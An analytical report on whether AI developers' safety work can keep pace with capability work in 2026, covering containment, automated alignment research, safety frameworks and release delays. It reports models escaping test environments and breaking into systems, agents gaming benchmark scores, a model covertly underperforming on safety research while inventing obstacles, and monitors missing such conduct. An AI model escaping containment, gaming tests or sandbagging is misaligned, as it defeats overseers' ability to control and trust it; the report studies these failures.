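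A developer may cut the closed design period short if a rival starts to catch up. Nobody has started such a period yet, so there is no direct example, but the changes of first place in early 2026 show how little warning a leader might get. The developer is most exposed near the end, when it has used up most of its lead and still has to do the final checks on the whole design. Even a convincing rumour that a rival is close could be enough, because the developer cannot see other companies' internal models.

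The developer may find other uses for the contained AI. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove results on hundreds of mathematical problems. Neither company had reserved its model for safety work, so neither broke a promise. But a company will find it hard to restrict such a capable AI to one project for two years, and some people Mills spoke to already suggest selling science and business products that use models the companies don't release.

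The risk that a contained AI would be diverted to military use is easy to believe, but so far it is supported only by argument. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A government that knew of a contained AI with such abilities would have an obvious reason to ask for access, especially if it was paying for the project.

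Researchers already move between AI companies regularly and take what they know with them, so a rival could learn the main ideas behind a design without stealing anything. Theft of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be worse. The thief would have the AI itself without its containment, and the developer would lose most of its lead almost immediately. There is no example yet of this happening during a closed design period.

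A rival may release a model that is nearly as good, as has already happened to developers that were selling their models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, an open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Open-weight models tend to look better on public tests than they really are, so the true gap was probably wider than these results suggest.

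After a release like that, customers could buy or download most of what a one-shot developer was withholding, so the developer would be giving up revenue for less and less benefit. Containing its own AI would also no longer protect anyone from the AI's capabilities, because people elsewhere could run a similar model without containment. Some people who have worked on oracle AI assume that disaster would follow if several organisations had such a system for long, and ask what a single organisation could achieve if it had the only one for about six months.

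### Containment and secrecy in 2026

A closed design period also works only if the developer can contain the AI. In July 2026, isolation alone failed to contain capable OpenAI models, which escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI named the incident as a sign of growing risk and paused frontier training in August.

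The incident is better evidence against careless containment than against containment in general. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for that test. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on its public versions when they broke into three companies during tests. A developer whose whole plan depended on a closed design period would presumably be more careful. But OpenAI disclosed another escape in September, after it had good reason to be careful.

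Containment would also have to hold for much longer during a design period than during a test. Suppose, for illustration, that a contained AI has a 2% chance of escaping in any given month. The chance that it escapes is then about 11% over six months and about 52% over three years. Better containment lowers the monthly chance, but for a plan that takes years, that chance has to be very low.

Secrecy looks even weaker. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the companies have unreleased models, roughly how capable those models are, and that the companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release. A rival would learn from this that it was behind, though not how to copy the models. In the models of AI races, knowing that it is behind is often enough to make a developer cut its own precautions.

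### Is keeping a model internal the same thing?

The debate Mills describes, in November 2026, was partly about whether companies should stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. Some participants also questioned whether to train new models at all. Researchers worried that smarter models would be able to deceive the people overseeing them, and some employees feared that executives would put profit first. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers training and internal use as well as releases.

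That reply is right about how companies now use models internally. Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a research fellow at the policy think tank GovAI, said models inside the labs have often not been through much safety testing and may run without internal safeguards. An internal model may also have access to the company's code and computers, which makes it both useful and dangerous.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats containment during research, internal deployment and public deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. In those terms, a company that keeps a model internal stops at the second stage, while a one-shot developer stays at the first for months or years and uses the AI only to answer questions about the successor.

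The two also have opposite effects on the developer's lead. A company that uses its best model internally can use it to help develop the next one and may pull further ahead, whereas a company in a closed design period gives up most of that acceleration, and its lead shrinks. A company could easily drift from a closed design period into internal use, since it would only have to give the contained AI a second task.

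### A developer with no deadlines

The case for a one-shot plan is much better for a developer that is far ahead or backed by a state. Such a developer has no release deadlines and no customers waiting for the next model. If a late check finds a flaw in the foundations of the design, the developer can throw the design away and start again. It also has time for slow work, such as a year-long trial or an independent team that repeats the whole analysis. A company that sells a new model every few months doesn't have that freedom, however responsible its managers are.

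Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* describes one way this might happen, which it calls "dominance". In this scenario, a US government agency or a leading private company makes a decisive breakthrough, such as automating AI research from end to end. Its lead over foreign competitors then gives it time to work on safety. If the lead lasted three years, work at ten times human speed would amount to about 30 years of human work, enough for the lower estimate. Waiting also has some value in itself, since in three years a competitor might suffer a setback or governments might reach an agreement.

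A state would have difficulty getting into that position and then using it for safety. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* warns that a state seeking a strategic advantage alone intensifies the race and undermines international cooperation. Rivals that see the attempt have good reason to speed up, steal what they can, or start a similar project, so the state's lead may be shorter than it expected. The state would also face deadlines, even without customers. A government that paid for the lead to stay ahead of a foreign power is unlikely to wait while that power catches up, and the people running the project would have to persuade it to.

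According to the same analysis, states developing AI cooperatively could still switch to seeking an advantage alone, but switching from competition to cooperation is far harder. A state that gambled on a three-year lead and found that it had only nine months would have to ask for help from the countries it had been trying to get ahead of.

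## Does safety work keep up with capability work from one model to the next?

A lead of a few months probably rules out a one-shot plan, but it does not rule out a generational plan, which needs no single long pause. The developer must still do enough safety work on each model before the next one arrives. If that work falls a little short each time, the shortfalls add up, and the developer eventually builds a model that its methods cannot align.

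### Why safety research needs current models

The case for spreading safety work over many models starts from the idea that researchers learn most from systems that already show some of the behaviour they worry about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses this idea to explain why a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so researchers would have had little to examine. Amodei compares studying them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Models in 2026 deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Pachocki's remark that OpenAI's alignment advances have depended on general progress supports the same view.

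A company in a race can always use this argument to justify building its next model, because the next model will always be more informative than the current one. Amodei instead proposes slowing down now that there is something worth studying.

It is also only a partial objection to a one-shot plan, because a one-shot developer can study its current, contained model. But without a series of models, its researchers cannot easily see which faults fade as capability grows and which get worse.

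### What automated researchers have done so far

Two studies from Anthropic, in April and August 2026, tested whether AI agents can do alignment research themselves. In the April study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher looks for a training method that gets the strong model to do better than its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

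(*P* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*),

where *P* is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak one, *W* is the weak model's own performance, and *S* is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. They did best when each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

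The agents' methods carried over unevenly to other problems. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it still doubled the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the stronger methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect this was partly because they tested only one method in one simple form, but they also found that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. The student model in the original experiment had 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the failure gives some support to Amodei's claim that safety research needs current models.

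In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but most of the study concerned much smaller models. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten failures one at a time, including deception, flattery and following instructions hidden in a document. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score was the geometric mean, across those benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 53%. This made it hard for an agent to do well by training for one test.

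The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the distance and the human researchers 20%, but those numbers exaggerate the difference because they compare the best of many automated attempts with the average human proposal. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The human researchers also could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The difference in cost is easier to interpret, since an automated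 researcher cost about $4 an hour to run and the human researchers earned $150.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference to their results. For failures this well defined, people seem to contribute most by deciding what to measure and building the benchmarks.

The fixes may also have made the model worse at following instructions. For all ten failures, the trained model scored lower on this, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues accepted these methods because their test was too small to distinguish such a drop from chance. If the drops are real, they are a safety tax that customers would notice.

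In the test on Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This result is better than April's attempt on a production model, but it has limits. Sonnet 5 was only two points behind Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's capability index, or about one month of progress at the rate Epoch AI uses. The agent also used Petri to improve its data, and Petri then supplied the final score. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on other tasks.

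### Work that a machine cannot score

Both studies used problems with an objective score so that the agents could learn quickly from each attempt without waiting for a person. Chen and colleagues also chose such problems because they are safer to automate. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that an automated researcher is more dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people have to judge the results and can miss the AI's errors. On a benchmark, a bad method gets a bad score however well the agent argues for it.

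The hardest part of the generational cycle, judging whether the next model is scheming, has no such benchmark. An automated researcher could overlook the same possibility as its human reviewers, so its assessment could convince everyone and still be wrong. Anthropic hopes to reduce this problem by using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents on vaguer tasks. But in its summary of the April study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic warns that the result is "certainly not a sign" that frontier models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

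Agents cheat even when there is a score. In April, some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. Others trained the same model repeatedly and kept the version that happened to score best. On coding problems, the model was supposed to predict whether a program worked, but agents ran the program instead. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. In August, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 involved rerunning in the hope of a lucky result. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, though they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

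Still, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. This is some evidence for Clymer's hopeful view of human review, and against the claim that catching sabotage is about as hard as doing the research. But the evidence comes from problems where scoring the solutions had already covered much of the checking.

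OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) described a different fault. OpenAI staff had seen the GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. In a later comparison on matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the task looked like capability research and about 10% when it looked like safety research, and it did not disclose that it had done less. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no difference.

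The finding concerns one model and certain kinds of safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and some safety research does look harmful out of context. For example, researchers may teach a model to evade a monitor in order to test the monitor. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, so it objects mainly to the concealment. Researchers who get a refusal know they need another way to do the work, but hidden underperformance can lead them to give up on a method that would have succeeded.

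OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company has not found the exact cause. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had graded tasks in matching versions, which open-ended research projects lack. The contained AI in a one-shot plan could underperform in the same way, and its developer would have fewer earlier models to compare it with. In a generational plan, the fault could also persist, because the model that does poor safety work would help align its successor.

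### Will companies use AI for safety work?

Some sceptics expect the generational plan to fail simply because companies will not assign enough AI labour to it. AI companies already employ many talented people, but only a small minority work on alignment. Managers could have moved more staff to alignment by now if they thought it was the best use of good researchers, so they will probably divide their AI workers in much the same way. The leading company will also still have a rival a few months behind, so it will have the same reason to concentrate on capabilities as it does now.

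A company could answer that today's models are not dangerous enough, and that it will change its priorities when they are. That promise may be sincere, but it is hard to believe if the company expects the race to be closest at that point.

A more interesting reply accepts that the share for safety will stay small. Suppose that 5% of a company's research effort goes to safety, that people alone would do an amount *L* of research each month, and that new models would arrive every *T* months. If AI makes all research *k* times faster, the company does *kL* of research a month, but models arrive every *T*/*k* months. The safety work done for each model is

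0.05 × *kL* × *T*/*k* = 0.05 × *L* × *T*.

The *k* cancels out, so each model gets as much safety work as before, however fast research becomes.

This is enough only if AI speeds up safety and capability research equally and each model needs no more safety work than the last. If the work needed grew by 20% with each model, it would be about two and a half times as large after five models, and a constant share would cover only 40% of it. The formula also leaves out anything that takes a fixed amount of time, however fast research goes. If models arrive twice as often, customers use each one for half as long before the next replaces it, and faults that take months to appear may go unnoticed.

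In September 2026, Anthropic proposed several ways of tracking AI development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It has published estimates that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Research led by AI agents used about 12%.

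Six per cent is low for a company that presents itself as unusually careful, and it fits the sceptics' account of its priorities. But Anthropic points out, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so the figure does not measure total effort. For example, a team that audits models could include a tenth of a company's researchers but use only 1% of its computing power.

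The figures also cover only one week. Testing the constant-share reply would require knowing whether the share stays constant over several models and whether the safety work each model needs is growing. Neither figure measures how Anthropic divides its AI agents between safety and capability research, which is what the dispute is about.

OpenAI tried to reserve computing power for safety work by promising its Superalignment team 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never come close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

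Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company's total grew. The promise covered 20% of what the company had in 2023, so a tenfold increase in the total would have left the team with 2%. The sceptics would have predicted the broken promise, and OpenAI made that promise publicly when it was well ahead of most rivals, but one case does not settle how other companies will behave.

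A company could also expand safety research without slowing its capability research, by taking computing power from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, under a regulator that limits how much customers lose. In the baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety, with more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also takes computing power from capability research. The 75% is an assumption, as in Gan's other model.

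Such a policy would let a developer improve safety by giving up revenue instead of lead time. That is attractive in a race, but it makes a generational plan harder to fund, because customers pay for most of the next model. A company that served its customers worse than its rivals did would soon lose customers, unless a regulator imposed the same rule on everyone.

### How much faster has research become?

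The constant-share reply also holds only if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. The best evidence on capability research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further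 over the next year.

These estimates are uncertain. Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Competition therefore also limits what the public can learn about how fast AI development is moving.

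Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that computing power also speeds up progress. Counting it separately brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

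(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

For example, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would require labour to be 5.3 times as productive if computing power stayed the same, or three times as productive if computing power doubled.

AI must have sped up individual researchers by more than it sped up the models' progress, because progress also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's headline figure to estimate the speed-up in labour. Part of a model's improvement comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas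 sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, makes a more cautious calculation. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, although some METR colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

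METR's assessment measures capability on well-specified tasks, so it does not show whether alignment research has also doubled its pace. Under the formula, safety research could gain more than capability research, because safety research seems to depend more on labour and less on computing power. If AI made labour ten times as productive and computing power stayed the same, capability research would go about 3.5 times as fast, using Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour. Safety research would go about 6.3 times as fast if its weight on labour were 0.8.

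That advantage disappears if people have to do enough of the work themselves. If a quarter of safety research is human judgement that AI cannot speed up, and the rest goes 6.3 times faster, safety research as a whole goes only 2.7 times faster and falls behind capability research. The weights and the quarter are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how much of safety research needs human judgement. Capability research needs human judgement too, though a benchmark can replace more of it.

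### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, describes two competing feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the safety loop, people safely use AI to work on alignment, measure risks and restrain the growth of capabilities, which lets them safely use more capable AI. The safety loop has to stay strong enough to contain whatever the capability loop produces.

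Carlsmith hopes that developers can do much of this work in a "sweet spot", where AI can help a great deal but cannot yet overpower people. Competition shortens the time they have in that range. If it would have lasted two years at Anthropic's earlier pace, it would last about one year at the pace METR estimates. Since the safety loop includes restraint, developers can help safety work keep up either by speeding it up or by slowing capability work down, as Amodei and Pachocki propose.

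Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, expects automation to favour the capability loop because capability work is easier to score. A team can check whether a model writes better code by running the code, but it has no comparable test for whether a model would betray its developers under some future circumstance. The automated researchers did so well in the April and August studies because someone had first turned a safety problem into one a machine could score.

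Chen and colleagues share part of this concern. Their agents could test a method in about half an hour, but more serious failures might appear only when a model works independently for days. Five agents in parallel can run 150 half-hour tests in 15 hours. If each test took three days, the same number would take three months, and a competitor could release a new model in that time. Chen and colleagues do not expect alignment progress to stop, but they think it may be slower than capability progress, where feedback is easier to get.

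Lermen's argument is strong for problems like scheming but weaker for everyday faults. Automated audits can now measure some behaviour that people once had to judge by reading transcripts, and developers can build more of them. Capability research is also moving into areas that are hard to score, such as choosing which scientific question to pursue. But the faults most likely to make a generational plan fail are the hardest to measure, so averaging the speed-up across all safety work would be misleading.

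Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. For now, people do most of this design work, and they already see little of what AI agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. Developers also have to keep renewing their benchmarks, because the old ones become too easy for more capable models. If models arrive twice as often, people have half as long to design new benchmarks.

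## Do safety standards hold when a release is due?

Under a generational plan, a developer has to decide before every release whether it has done enough safety work, often with a launch date already planned. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which test results require them to add safeguards, delay or stop. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their frameworks with competitors in mind. In the summer of 2026, both also held back work on their most capable models, mostly for a few weeks at a time.

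### How a framework leads to a decision

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the frameworks share a commitment to test for dangerous capabilities during training, before release and after it, and to try to draw out everything the model can do. They also commit the developer to halting development or release if its protections are too weak for what it finds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee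 oversees the decision.

The thresholds are fairly specific. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is much vaguer. In its first framework, OpenAI tried to be more exact by scoring the risk that remained after safeguards, although someone still had to choose the score. OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below.

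A deadline probably does the most harm when leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, because they are also responsible for the launch. To meet it, the company may shorten the tests its leaders rely on or relax its requirements. The leaders may also be tempted to settle for a model that is safer than the last one, whether or not it is safe enough.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months after training finished, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. Some o3 testers had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

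A simple model shows how much this could matter. If testers find a particular fault after *m* months on average, and are equally likely to find it at any moment, their chance of finding it within *t* months is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

With *m* = 2, six months of testing finds the fault 95% of the time, one month finds it 39% of the time, and one week about 11%. Testers would have to work 26 times as fast to be as thorough in one week as in six months.

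OpenAI hopes that automation can provide much of that speed. In an update to its framework the same month, it explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests had to keep up. It had built a growing set of automated tests, and experts would continue to do slower "deep dives". Automated testing seems reasonable for faults that already have a test, particularly when a new model differs little from the last. It helps less with a danger that nobody has thought to test for, which a person might discover after two months of trying things.

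Going back to six months of testing would be difficult for a developer that releases models often. If it finished a new model every two months and tested each for six, it would always have three models in testing, and its customers would be using one that was three generations old. A rival that tested for two weeks would be selling a much better model. The newspaper's reporting shows that testing time fell sharply, but not that OpenAI released a dangerous model as a result.

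### Looser requirements

The April 2025 update also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

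There is a case for the clause, since OpenAI protects few people by withholding a dangerous model if anyone can already use a similar one from a rival. But the clause also gives the least careful company a great deal of influence over everyone else's standards. If three developers' safeguards rate 10, 8 and 3 on some scale, and the first two have this clause, both could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent that, but OpenAI would assess the risk itself, probably while losing customers to the rival.

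Anthropic went further and withdrew a central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. If Anthropic could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind.

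Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic as arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. The company had also hoped that the industry would reach a consensus on the risks by then, but it had not.

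Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic sees, but they no longer have a clear rule for what the company must do when its safeguards are not ready.

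Anthropic's reasoning matches the race models, in which a leader that spends more time on safety than its lead allows lets a less careful rival win. It is convincing for a company level with its rivals, but less so for one that is several months ahead and could pause without losing first place. It also applies to almost any precaution that would set back a company acting alone, so it gives little guidance on which precautions to keep.

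In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much, since Anthropic had seemed the most likely to keep them. Dropping a promise openly is more honest than breaking it under pressure later, but the promise was made in advance to bind the company when keeping it became hard.

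The change may also matter outside Anthropic, because company frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI notes. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, about once every five weeks. Revisions can tighten a policy as well as loosen it, but frequent changes make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to a particular version.

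### Safer than the last model, or safe enough?

On 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), which gives its reasons for thinking the model was ready. Much of the evidence compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Another test gave the models chances to break into surrounding systems when their assigned task was too hard. Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never tried.

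These are large improvements. A comparison on the same test is good evidence of the direction of change, but weaker evidence of how much danger remains. If an attacker made ten independent attempts at the refusal rates above, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time with Astra and more than 99% of the time with Sol. These figures don't estimate actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other defences. They do show that a model can be far safer than its predecessor and still fail often against a persistent attacker.

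Even if a model causes no trouble in 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This estimate assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, but a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently.

The more serious difficulty is that a new model usually does more than the old one. Expected harm is roughly

(chance of failure per task) × (number of tasks) × (damage per failure).

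A model that fails half as often as its predecessor can still do more harm. If customers give it twice as many tasks, and its greater skill makes each failure three times as damaging, expected harm triples. Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and Sol had not, so a failure by Astra could do much more damage.

The comparison also depends on what the developer chooses to measure. According to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, although OpenAI called it the company's safest model to date. That matters because one of the added safeguards was closer monitoring of its written reasoning. Fortune (2026) points out that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Pachocki replied that OpenAI designs its training to make concealment less likely. Astra may well have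 been both better behaved than Sol and harder to supervise, and there is no obvious way to combine the two in a single score.

The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI designed, ran and reported such tests itself. OpenAI relied on comparisons and also on its own judgment that Astra's safeguards met the framework's requirement for release. But it gave no figure for the most remaining risk it would have accepted.

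### Delays in the summer and autumn of 2026

Companies did hold models back in 2026. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet. It then resumed the work piece by piece.

On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI slowed the model's development and extended its testing, as its framework required. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI collected more evidence of alignment on a smaller scale. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

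OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning and tests in which models at Sol's level or above use tools. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

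Before release, Astra needed safeguards against misuse by people and against its own unauthorised actions. OpenAI also tightened isolation, encrypted saved versions of the model, and required an alignment test before staff could use it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was released on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities.

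Anthropic's position changed over the same weeks. On 14 August it argued that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 1 September it had disclosed that it had slowed some training and testing after incidents involving its own models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, and researchers who normally work on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, worked on safeguards and security instead. This presumably delayed pretraining, though nobody has published by how much. AInauten's summary, under the same title, adds that some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning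 stopped for several weeks.

On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

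| What the company held back | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | After the July incident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | More than two weeks |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6 Astra | From 7 August | Just under four weeks until the limited release |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning | After incidents in July | Several weeks, with some still paused in September |
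| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Five to nine weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra came out |

The August delays are the best example of a framework working as written, because OpenAI applied the rules for a Critical model before it was certain that Astra was one. Anthropic paused some of its work even though, six months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause, so a company may hold back without a binding rule. But Anthropic alone chose which work to stop. Under its old policy, outsiders would have had a standard to check that choice against.

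### Why a few weeks are affordable

A developer that releases models often can tolerate a short delay because it has an older model to sell and a newer one on the way. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 only 25 days after releasing GPT-6, and customers missed an upgrade but could keep using GPT-6. A one-shot developer has no earlier version on sale, and a fault in the successor it is building delays the whole plan.

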